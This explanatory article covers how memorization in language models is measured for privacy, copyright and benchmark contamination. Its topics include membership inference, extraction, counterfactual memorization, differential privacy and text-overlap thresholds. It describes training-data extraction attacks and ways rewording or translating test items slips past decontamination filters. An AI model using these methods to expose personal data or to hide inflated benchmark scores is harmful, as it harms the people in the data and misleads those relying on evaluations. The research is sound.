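# Measuring memorization in language models for privacy, copyright and benchmark contamination

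## What is measured, and why three disputes depend on it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a large collection of existing text, called its training data. Most of what it retains is general, such as spelling, grammar and common facts. Some of it is specific to a single document, and a model can sometimes output a paragraph of its training data word for word. Researchers call the specific part memorization, and over the past decade they have developed several ways to measure it. Three disputes now depend on those measurements. The first is about privacy, and whether a model reveals personal details. The second is about copyright, where authors and publishers argue that models copy their works. The third is about benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. A high score means little if the questions and answers were in the model's training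 data.

One training set can contain all three kinds of text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) deliberately built such a set by adding documents to ordinary web text, then trained language models on it. One added document is a biography, generated from a template, of a Dora Sloan. It describes her as a competitive diver from Phoenix, Arizona, born on May 15, 1968, and gives her email address and a long identification number. Other additions are short passages from little-read books in the Gutenberg collection, which stand in for copyrighted books. Others are items from WinoGrande, a benchmark in which the model has to fill in a blank in a sentence. In some of the training copies, the blank was already filled in with the right answer.

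After training, the researchers could test the model on each text. For Dora Sloan, they could give the model her name and a few facts about her and see whether it supplies her university. For the book passage, they could compare how well the model predicts it with how well it predicts passages that were not in its training data. For the WinoGrande item, they could check whether the model gets it right more often than a model that was not trained on it. These tests produce different measures (a rate of correct guesses about a person, a probability and a test score), and it is not obvious that they measure the same thing.

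Researchers connected privacy and copyright early. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021) named both the misuse of personal information and copyright infringement as consequences of memorization. Work on contamination, the presence of benchmark items in training data, began separately and with its own methods.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined training data in which fifty tokens averaged about 25 words. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far.

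The probability of a longer continuation follows by multiplication. Researchers usually cut a passage into a prefix, which they give the model as a prompt, and a suffix, which is the true continuation. If the prefix is "My phone number is", the suffix is the number. Write p₁ for the probability of the first suffix token after the prefix, p₂ for that of the second token after the prefix and the first token, and so on. Then

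P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The probability that a model will produce a given passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.61. At 0.90 each, the figure is about 0.005, so someone who repeats the prompt and samples tokens according to their probabilities can expect one exact copy in about 200 attempts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that a long training passage almost never gets a high probability unless the model has memorized it.

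Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the most probable token, and a token with probability 0.90 must be the most probable. The suffix that appears once in 200 random draws therefore appears every time under greedy decoding.

Loss expresses the same information on another scale. It is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.90 has a loss of 0.105, and one with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.010. Over fifty tokens, this small difference multiplies the probability of the exact suffix by nearly 120. Two studies of the same model can therefore give different impressions if one reports average loss and the other counts exact copies. In the Hubble experiments, for example, one of the larger models already had a significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four copies in the training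 data, but exact reproduction began to differ only at sixteen copies.

Low loss alone does not establish memorization, because any competent model can predict some text, such as a list of consecutive numbers. Carlini, Lee and colleagues therefore gave two models of similar size the same prompts, drawn from a sample that over-represented heavily duplicated text. GPT-Neo, whose training data included the passages, completed 40% of the fifty-token suffixes exactly. GPT-2, trained on a different collection, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

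Memorization in the strict sense is information in a model about a specific training text beyond what general predictability explains. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *TRAP* that most memorization scores are based on this idea, since they check whether a model gives a token more probability than some reference would. One useful reference is a matched control, a text that resembles the one being tested but was certainly not in the training data.

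### Four families of measurement

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this test for classifiers, models that sort records into categories. The attacker has a complete record and can query the model, which returns a probability for each category. The attacker first trains several "shadow models" on similar data, knowing which records went into each, and then trains another model to distinguish their outputs on members from their outputs on non-members. The work was motivated partly by medical privacy, since anyone who learns that a patient's record helped train a model for a certain disease may learn that the patient has the disease. The simplest version for language models needs no shadow models. It computes the model's loss on the text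 and classifies the text as a member if the loss is below a threshold. This requires token probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model (one with downloadable parameters) but which a chat window does not show.

Extraction takes a model and a set of prompts and returns text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) brought it to large models in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated many samples from GPT-2, ranked them by signs of unusual confidence, and selected 1,800 candidates. GPT-2's creators helped confirm that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One of these contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

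The ranking step was a form of membership inference. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* explains that a sequence is probably memorized when one model has high confidence in it and a second, equally accurate model does not. Some later attacks need only prompts, so they also work on production models, the commercial systems that outsiders can reach only through an interface. To confirm memorization, someone still has to find the output in the training data or in a source that was very likely part of it.

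Text overlap compares two bodies of text and requires no model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3, was an early large-scale use of the method on benchmarks. It described the detection of test contamination as a field without established best practices. The developers had tried to remove overlaps with test sets before training, but a bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore flagged, roughly, every test item that shared a run of thirteen words with the training data, and compared the model's score on the whole test with its score on the unflagged items. This check requires access to the training data. Extraction studies also use string matching, to compare a model's output with the original text. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists the longest stretch shared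 by the two as one of the measures used frequently in current work.

Contamination detectors are used when a developer does not disclose the training data. Given a benchmark and a model, they return evidence that the model was trained on some of the items or, in some designs, an estimate of how much the score is inflated. The access they need ranges from token probabilities to the model's answers alone. Many use signals from membership inference, and *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) warns that these signals can be weak for modern models and sensitive to small changes in wording. A detector has an advantage over a membership test on a single text because it pools hundreds or thousands of items. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) points out that a weak signal on each item can still accumulate over a large benchmark.

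### False positives, power and AUC

Membership tests and contamination detectors can raise false alarms or miss real cases. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that a test flags. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists; for a membership test, this is the share of members it flags. Many papers summarize both with the AUC, the probability that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. The invented counts below are for two tests, each run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

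| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Power | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 110 | 10 | 11% | 1% | 0.55 |
| Test B | 550 | 450 | 55% | 45% | 0.55 |

Both tests have the same AUC (counting pairs with equal verdicts as half), but they differ greatly as evidence. Test A flags members eleven times as often as non-members. Test B flags members only slightly more often, so its verdict on any single text is almost no evidence of membership.

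Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found a real example similar to Test B. On an image classifier, the simple loss attack was about 60% accurate but identified no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting power at a low false positive rate.

Even Test A would mislead someone who ran it over a large archive. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents were in the training data. The test would flag about 110 members and 990 non-members, so nine in ten flags would be wrong. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) raised this objection to early results, which omitted the false positive rate even though most texts are non-members in practice. The problem is worse in a lawsuit. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue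 that an outsider cannot bound the false positive rate for a production model, because doing so requires knowing how the model would behave if its developer had left out the disputed text.

How much a negative result tells us depends on the test's power, the share of members it detects. Test A misses 89% of members. Shihab and colleagues point out that a benchmark contamination detector can return "no evidence" either because the benchmark is clean or because the audit was too weak. Power also varies with how often the text appeared in training. In the largest Hubble model, the loss test had an AUC of 0.54 on biographies that appeared once, 0.90 on those that appeared sixteen times and 1.0 on those that appeared sixty-four times.

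### Five separate claims

Parties to the three disputes often slide from one claim to another. There are five, and each needs its own evidence.

Exposure is the claim that a text was in the training data, with a certain number of copies and at a certain time. Text overlap can settle it directly where the training data are open. Membership inference and contamination detectors work back to it from the model's behaviour. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as the same text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, treat a text as a non-member only if the training data contain no near-duplicate within a stated distance, since minor variations in syntax do not make the content new to the model. (Some papers use "exposure" for an unrelated score, the rank of a secret among decoys.)

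Memorization is a claim about what a model holds, and showing that a text was in the training data does not establish it, because models do not memorize all of their training data. The evidence comes from comparing loss or generation probability with matched controls, or from a successful extraction. Definitions vary. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into exact, approximate, prompt-based and influence-based kinds. Writers on copyright tend to use stricter definitions. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, as quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, require that one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work.

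Extraction is the claim that the model outputs memorized text, exactly or nearly so, and only extraction attacks test it directly. A matching output does not always establish this claim, because a capable model told to repeat a sentence in its prompt will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried this with 3,000 texts from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, and found equal success rates. A failed extraction is also weak evidence, since the text may still have been in the training data and the model may still have memorized it.

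Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that is due to contamination. Text overlap can identify suspect items, but measuring inflation requires comparing scores. The GPT-3 analysis shows how much overlap and inflation can differ. It flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension tests, but in every overlap the developers inspected, the training data contained the source passage without the questions and answers. On LAMBADA, the contamination seemed genuine and substantial, yet the score on the clean items was within 0.5% of the full score. On PIQA, the score was three points lower on the clean items, but a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the flagged items were simply easier.

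None of the four families measures unlawfulness, which is a legal conclusion. Authors Alliance counts roughly 100 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues group the issues in the language model suits into three: whether the law permits training on protected works, whether the model itself is a copy, and whether its outputs reproduce the works. Exposure is relevant mainly to the training issue, memorization to the status of the model, and extraction to the outputs, though the legal tests also involve many other factors.

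Privacy harm can come from exposure or from extraction. Exposure alone harms the hospital patient in Shokri's example, even if the model never outputs any of the record. The person whose contact details came out of GPT-2 was harmed by extraction. Those details were already public, but the model reproduced them outside the setting where that person had shared them. Someone who relies on a benchmark can disregard both kinds of harm, and even proof of exposure, as long as the score did not change.

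## What follows in theory from each measure

Contamination changed a score if a model trained with the test items scores differently from one trained without them. Memorization can be defined by the same kind of comparison. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defined a classifier's memorization of a training example as the probability that the trained model gives the example its recorded label, minus the probability that it would do so if that example were removed from the training set. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* and called it counterfactual memorization.

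### Counterfactual memorization

For a text x, the definition is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x)] − E[M(A(S′), x)]

Here S and S′ are random subsets of a larger collection; S contains x and S′ does not. A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model trained on S. M is a score for how well a model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in x for which the model's top prediction is correct, but a probability or a loss would also work. E is an average over the choice of subsets and the randomness of training. Averaging is needed because two training runs differ slightly even on the same data, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one text. Memorization is the average score with x in the training data minus the average score without it.

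Computing this directly takes a great deal of compute. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, calculated that removing one example at a time from a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example is in some training sets and missing from others, so the same models can be used for every example. Zhang and colleagues did this with 400 small language models per dataset. Nobody can do this for a production model, so practical measures replace part of the formula with something that takes less compute.

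Counterfactual memorization also depends on what the researcher removes. If a news report appears on thirty websites, removing one copy changes little, because the model can still learn the same words from the others. Zhang and colleagues found that, among texts with near-duplicates, counterfactual memorization tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found that records with near-duplicates had about a third of the counterfactual memorization of unique records, yet the model's output scored about five times as high on a standard measure of similarity to them. For a novelist, or for someone whose address is on forty web pages, the relevant comparison is with a model that saw none of the copies.

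### Three invented texts

The numbers below are invented. Text A is a common licence clause and Text B is an unusual paragraph, each with a fifty-token suffix. Text C is a multiple-choice test question whose wording the model cannot reproduce. The score is the probability the model assigns to the exact suffix for A and B, and to the correct answer for C.

| | Score without the text in training | Score with it | Difference | Difference in bits (log₂ of the ratio) |
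|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Text B | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ | 33 |
| Text C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

A model may output one text, A, in about six attempts out of ten whether or not it trained on it, so A is reproducible but barely memorized. Training may make another text, B, ten billion times more probable, which is strong memorization, yet someone prompting the model would still need about 10³⁰ attempts to see B once. On the plain probability scale, B looks less memorized than A. The logarithmic scale is better for measuring what a model has memorized, and the probability scale is better for measuring what it is likely to output, so any memorization figure should be reported with its scale.

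Extraction measures only the score with the text, so it counts Text A as a success and misses Text B. This matters a great deal for short or formulaic text, but hardly at all for a long and distinctive passage, because the passage's score without the text is close to zero.

Membership inference is closer to the full formula. The tester has one model and has to decide whether it was trained on the text. Training many models with the text and many without it would give two distributions of the text's loss. Counterfactual memorization, on the logarithmic scale, is the distance between their averages, and a membership test works well when that distance is large compared with the spread. For Text B, the distance in total log-probability is 23 (in natural logarithms). If the values follow bell curves, the best test has an AUC above 0.99 when retraining typically shifts the total by 5, but only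 0.76 when it typically shifts the total by 23. Experiments have produced the pattern of Text B. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a membership score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, with an extraction rate of zero.

The simple loss test does not estimate what the loss would be if the model had not been trained on the text. It would flag Text A whether or not the model was trained on it, because the loss is very low in both cases. Reference models and matched controls supply the missing estimate.

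Both instruments can miss Text C. If training changes only the model's prediction of the answer, and not of the hundred-token question, the average loss falls by about 0.008, which ordinary variation could easily hide. But if 200 items in a 1,000-item benchmark behave like Text C, the score rises by ten percentage points.

These cases show which inferences hold between the five claims.

| Established claim | Further claim | Does it follow? |
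|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Memorization | No. Text A was in training and its probability barely moved. |
| Memorization | Exposure | Yes, to the text or a near-duplicate, if the estimate of the score without the text is sound. |
| Memorization | Extraction | Only if the resulting probability is high enough for the number of attempts. Text B fails. |
| The model outputs the text | Memorization | Only if a model without the text would be very unlikely to output it. Text A fails. |
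| Memorization | Score inflation | Only if what the model retained changes a graded answer, as in Text C. |
| Score inflation | Exposure and memorization | Yes for some of the items, but it does not identify them. |
| Score inflation | Extraction | No. Text C is not reproducible. |
| Any of these | Unlawful use | No. A legal rule has to connect the fact to liability. |

### Correcting extraction for common text

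Cases like Text A are not rare. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large datasets without duplicates, the extraction rate on training passages fell to almost exactly the rate on passages the models had never seen. They attribute all remaining extractions to generalization. Several researchers have therefore looked for a correction that does not require retraining.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, add a second condition. Their example is the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" simply because that name is a common placeholder. They require the suffix to be probable after its own prefix, and also much more probable there than after other prefixes:

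P(suffix | prefix) > m and P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix) > n

P(suffix) is estimated by giving the model 5,000 random passages from the training data as prompts and averaging the probability of the suffix across them. On the largest OPT and Llama models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences counted as memorized under the usual extraction criterion failed the added condition. The results of the two criteria differed most for four-token names of people, places and organizations. For 50 passages, a model was also retrained without the passage, and the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization.

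The ratio is useful for ranking passages, but the percentages should not be read as the true share of false alarms, because the threshold n is just the average ratio on a set of easily predicted sequences and guarantees no particular false positive rate. The ratio also corrects for only one kind of predictability. The numbers from 51 to 100 almost never follow a random web page but nearly always follow the numbers from 1 to 50, so the ratio would be very large for a sequence that nobody would call memorized.

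*Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, sorts extractable passages into those the model can guess, because the suffix continues a template or can largely be inferred from the prefix, and those it recalls. A classifier given only the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, distinguished guessed, recalled and non-memorized passages with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of at least 89% for each class. An older scheme that also separated passages by how often they were duplicated scored only 65% on its worst class. This suggests that guessing and recall are different processes inside the model, although both produce an exact copy.

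Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* how much the choice of measure can change a result. They trained models on artificial languages, where they knew how often each string occurred. With a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent of three strings counted as memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. Counterfactual memorization reversed the order, since a model can learn much of a frequent string from other strings that follow the same rules. At the point of best learning on a highly varied language, no strings counted as memorized under the fixed threshold, but nearly all did under the counterfactual measure. They also propose a stricter measure, contextual memorization, which counts a string as memorized only when the model's loss on it drops below the lowest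 loss a model ever reaches on that string without training on it.

### What differential privacy bounds

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure. Take two datasets that differ in one record. For any outcome that depends on the trained model, the guarantee requires

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

and the same with the two datasets exchanged. Smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Since this limits how much one record can change the result, it limits memorization directly. Feldman shows that even a weak version, which protects only the labels, caps his measure at e^ε − 1 + δ. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding an example can raise the probability of its label by at most 0.105.

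For membership inference, the outcome is "the test flags this text", so the test's power is at most e^ε times its false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1, a test that flags 1% of non-members can detect at most about 2.7% of members, so the clear separation described for Text B could not occur. The same inequality applies to reconstruction, where the outcome is "the model outputs this record".

The guarantee is less useful to a copyright owner because it limits how much a record changes the probability of an output but doesn't limit the probability itself. Text A's rise from 0.60 to 0.62 is well within ε = 1, but the model still outputs the passage most of the time. This can happen with a copyrighted passage that many other documents quote. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, because ε becomes kε for a group of k records. With twenty copies and ε = 1, the probability can change by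 a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The guarantee applies to the trained model, so it has no bearing on whether the developer was entitled to copy the book for training.

Without benchmark item Text C in its training data, the model answers the item wrongly with probability 0.6. With ε = 1, adding that one record can reduce this probability to 0.6/e, or about 0.22, which raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.4 to 0.78. The item's expected score can therefore almost double under a guarantee that makes membership inference on it nearly useless. If the whole benchmark is in the training data, the items form a group and the bound is even looser.

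### Why learning may require memorization

Models trained with privacy guarantees tend to be less accurate. Feldman cites 2017 results on photographs of house numbers, where the same models reached 92.8% accuracy without differential privacy and 82.7% with it. He argues that part of this loss is unavoidable.

His argument starts from the observation that real data contain many small subpopulations, such as a rare bird seen from an unusual angle. A training set of n examples will include many of these subpopulations only once. Some of these single examples represent subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n, which are likely to turn up again, so memorizing their labels improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. Others are outliers or errors, and memorizing them gains nothing. A learning algorithm cannot tell from one example which kind it has, so it has to memorize both to benefit from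 the useful ones.

Feldman uses this to show that a model's error is at least the best achievable error plus a fixed amount for each example that is the only one from its subpopulation and that the model fails to fit. That amount depends on how the subpopulation frequencies are distributed. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulations. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the optimum, which is around 15% with ten labels.

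The evidence from real images fits the theory, though the effect is modest. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing those examples lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

Memorizing a document involves much more than memorizing a label. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) partly extends the theory from labels to documents. It constructs prediction tasks, one of them a simplified form of next-token prediction, in which every nearly optimal model must encode almost everything about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. The reason is again that one example is not enough to determine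 which of its details matter. More data reduces the amount that must be memorized. In one of the problems analysed in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025), the information a model must retain beyond what is useful is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples from the same group.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear whether such results extend to typical datasets. Ghosh and colleagues did find that their language models had always memorized some strings by the time they learned a language best, but they trained those models on small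 datasets for many passes. Even if the theory does apply, it concerns what a model must store, and Brown and colleagues note that their bounds do not directly settle whether an attacker could recover the data. A developer who accepts that memorization is necessary can therefore still try to prevent extraction.

### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues used compression to estimate the total amount a model can memorize. A text to which a model gives probability p can be encoded in −log₂ p bits, so a model has memorized a text to the extent that it encodes the text in fewer bits than a good general model does. To exclude generalization, they trained small models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. If a trained model can encode such a sequence in 100 bits, it has memorized the other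 604.

They repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, and they took the maximum as the model's capacity. Across models with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters, capacity was roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

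The figure is a lower bound because training may not find the best possible encoding. It also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels instead of random sequences and obtained about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2 bits, based on stored facts.

Capacity is also a total, so it does not show which texts a model has memorized. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. If 3.6 bits per parameter held at that size, the model could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token, which is far too little to memorize most of its training data. But if a novel has 200,000 tokens and needs 3 bits per token beyond general knowledge of the language, the same capacity could hold about 48,000 such novels, so a low average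 does not rule out that the model memorized a particular book.

The same caution applies to Morris and colleagues' prediction for membership inference. They fitted a curve relating the success of the simple loss test to the ratio of capacity to dataset size, and it predicted results fairly well for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For models trained on a hundred or more tokens per parameter, the curve predicts a score of 0.5, no better than guessing. That prediction is for an average text in a collection without duplicates, and repetition makes a text much easier to detect, as it did for the Hubble biographies.

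## Matching text against a corpus

Researchers have to search a training set to find out how often, if at all, a text appeared in it, and the answer depends on what they count as a match. In extraction studies, they search for a model's output in a source, such as a novel or the training data. In decontamination, they search for benchmark items in the training data so that they can delete the documents that contain them. Both searches use the same few measures of overlap.

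### Five measures of overlap

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Exact n-gram matching tests whether two texts share at least one such run. The longest common substring is the longest run they share. ROUGE-L allows gaps. It finds the largest number of words that occur in both texts in the same order and divides that number by the length of one of the texts. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

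Coverage applies to a whole document:

coverage = (length of the source that lies inside at least one matching passage) / (total length of the source)

Researchers still have to define a matching passage. Cooper and colleagues slide a 50-token window along a book and count each window as a match if an open-weight model assigns its text a probability above a chosen threshold.

Suppose a novel contains the invented sentence "The old ferryman counted his coins twice before he untied the rope." Three models output these sentences:

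- Copied opening: "The old ferryman counted his coins twice and walked home through rain."
- Swapped words: "The old boatman counted his coins again before he loosened the rope."
- Paraphrase: "Twice the aged boatman checked his money, and only then cast off."

The scores below ignore capitals and punctuation and treat each word as one unit.

| | Copied opening | Swapped words | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
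| Exact 5-gram match | yes | no | no |
| Longest common substring | 7 words | 3 words | 1 word |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Edit distance | 5 | 3 | 11 |
| Coverage, counting runs of 5 words or more | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage, counting runs of 2 words or more | 58% | 75% | 0% |

The n-gram test and the longest common substring rank the copied opening as closest to the source, while ROUGE-L and edit distance rank the sentence with swapped words as closer. Coverage can give either ranking, depending on the minimum length set for a matching run. All five measures miss the paraphrase, although a reader would recognise the scene.

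### Where the usual thresholds come from

Extraction studies usually require a match of 50 tokens. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues attacked production models whose training data they could not see. They counted an output as memorized only if 50 or more tokens exactly matched a collection of text that probably resembled the training data. The reasoning, which *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) repeats, is that a long, unique passage is extremely unlikely to match by chance.

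A model that had never seen a passage but gave each correct next token a probability of 0.8, which is high, would reproduce 10 tokens in about 11% of attempts but 50 tokens in only about one in 70,000. Cooper and colleagues likewise found many false positives on Wikipedia at 10 tokens and almost none at 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words of ordinary prose, though it was only about 25 words in the training data that Carlini, Lee and colleagues examined.

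Decontamination looks for shorter runs of matching text. GPT-3's developers looked for 13 shared words. As Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, GPT-4's developers used 50 characters, or roughly nine words, and Llama 3's used 8 tokens. Later developers have often adopted these numbers as conventions. *MixtureVitae* (2025), for example, describes 13 as a common size.

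*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes current practice in detail. It searched the training documents for any 8-gram shared with an item from 208 benchmarks. It then extended each match token by token and scored the overlap, giving more weight to rare n-grams. Short items had to match more closely than long ones. It deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher. The highest contamination rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents.

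At such rates, wrongly deleting one document among billions hardly matters to a developer, whereas a false alarm in an extraction study is a false claim that a model memorized something. Short runs therefore make sense for decontamination, even though they produce many chance matches. For example, the nine-word run "Which of the following statements is true about the" appears in many quizzes. *MixtureVitae* removed common words and exam instructions before matching. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical models, used shared 8-grams only to find candidates and then aligned the two texts to discard incidental overlaps. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flagged any document with at least one shared 13-gram and treated the resulting counts as upper bounds.

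A match-length threshold chosen for detecting contamination can mislead when used to measure extraction, and vice versa. A shared run of 8 or 13 tokens is weak evidence of extraction. A 50-token threshold would miss many contaminated benchmark items. A 30-word question is usually too short to meet it, and changing one word in the middle of an 80-token question leaves no matching run of 50 tokens.

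The overlap threshold is hardest to choose when researchers need texts that a model has certainly not seen. A short threshold can exclude texts that are effectively new to the model, but a long one can admit texts that the model saw in slightly different words. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) filtered candidate non-members by their 13-gram overlap with the full training data of OLMo 2, an open model. No held-out files from arXiv or from Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical code, passed the filter, so the benchmark leaves out both sources. Technical writing probably contains so many standard phrases and formulas that almost any long document shares a 13-token sequence with the training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used a much longer threshold for a model from the same family. The researchers searched 8.3 TiB of training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40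 words and replaced 156 candidates as a result, but they acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

### Test items that escape the search

Developers have known since at least 2023 that rewording test items defeats text-matching filters. That year, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on reworded test items that standard filters did not catch, and the models' scores on the original items rose.

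Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss in real training data. They searched the data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, training items that differ from a test item in wording but teach a model how to solve it. They converted all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data into embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings), then had another language model judge the closest matches to each test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. GPT-3's 13-gram rule would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. All the filters they tried, combined, would have removed 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

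Their definition is broad, since it includes training items that pose a more general version of the test problem. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list. Any large collection of Python code will contain a function that does this, and a developer could reasonably call training on it learning to program. The effect on scores is harder to dismiss. When they fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 items in 10,000 were reworded versions of items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR items that had no duplicate in the data. A search for duplicates of individual test items could not flag these. The experiment shows that such contamination could raise scores, but not that it raised Olmo 3's, since they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in its data.

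Reformatting is a particular problem for matching code. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) compared benchmark solutions with training code using edit distance, which measures surface similarity, and syntax trees, which represent a program's structure and ignore names and spacing. Each method missed cases that the other caught. A solution that appeared in the training data as commented-out code scored 91 out of 100 on surface similarity and 0 on structure, while a function with different names scored 79 and 93. Using the higher of the two scores, they found perfect matches for 18.9% of the solutions in the HumanEval coding benchmark in The Stack, a code collection whose creators had already run a string-matching filter for HumanEval.

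Better matching takes a lot of computation, which helps explain why n-grams remain standard. Riddell and colleagues estimated that an exhaustive search of The Stack's Python files for MBPP alone would take 520,000 processor hours. They therefore compared structure only for the 500 closest surface matches to each solution.

Translating a test item removes almost every word it shares with the original. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* fine-tuned four small open-weight models on Arabic versions of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then tested them on the English originals. Accuracy rose in all four models. The largest gain was from 57.7% to 69.0%, and the smallest was from 55.3% to 58.1%. A membership test based on the models' token probabilities for the English items had an AUC below 0.5 in every MMLU condition, so it did not detect the contamination.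 The experiment did not include a comparison group trained on Arabic versions of other questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, which supplies a passage containing the answer.

Translated test items can also enter training data by accident. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) translated English documents into dozens of languages and released the corpus without decontamination, so any benchmark item in the English source may now exist in many languages. However, it found no consistent difference in scores between models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the English source.

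### Copying a plot without its words

A novel can also be copied in a way that no string search detects. US copyright law has recognised this since at least 1930, when the court in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* refused to limit protection to the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations".

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) built *CopyBench* to test for both literal and non-literal copying. For literal copying, they gave a model 200 words from a novel and compared its continuation with the next 50 words, counting a ROUGE-L score above 0.8 as a copy. For non-literal copying, they gave the model an opening based on one event from a novel and asked it to write an original story. GPT-4 had extracted about twenty key events per novel from published study guides, and a smaller model checked which of them appeared in the story. A story counted as copying events if it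 contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it used more than three of the novel's characters not named in the prompt.

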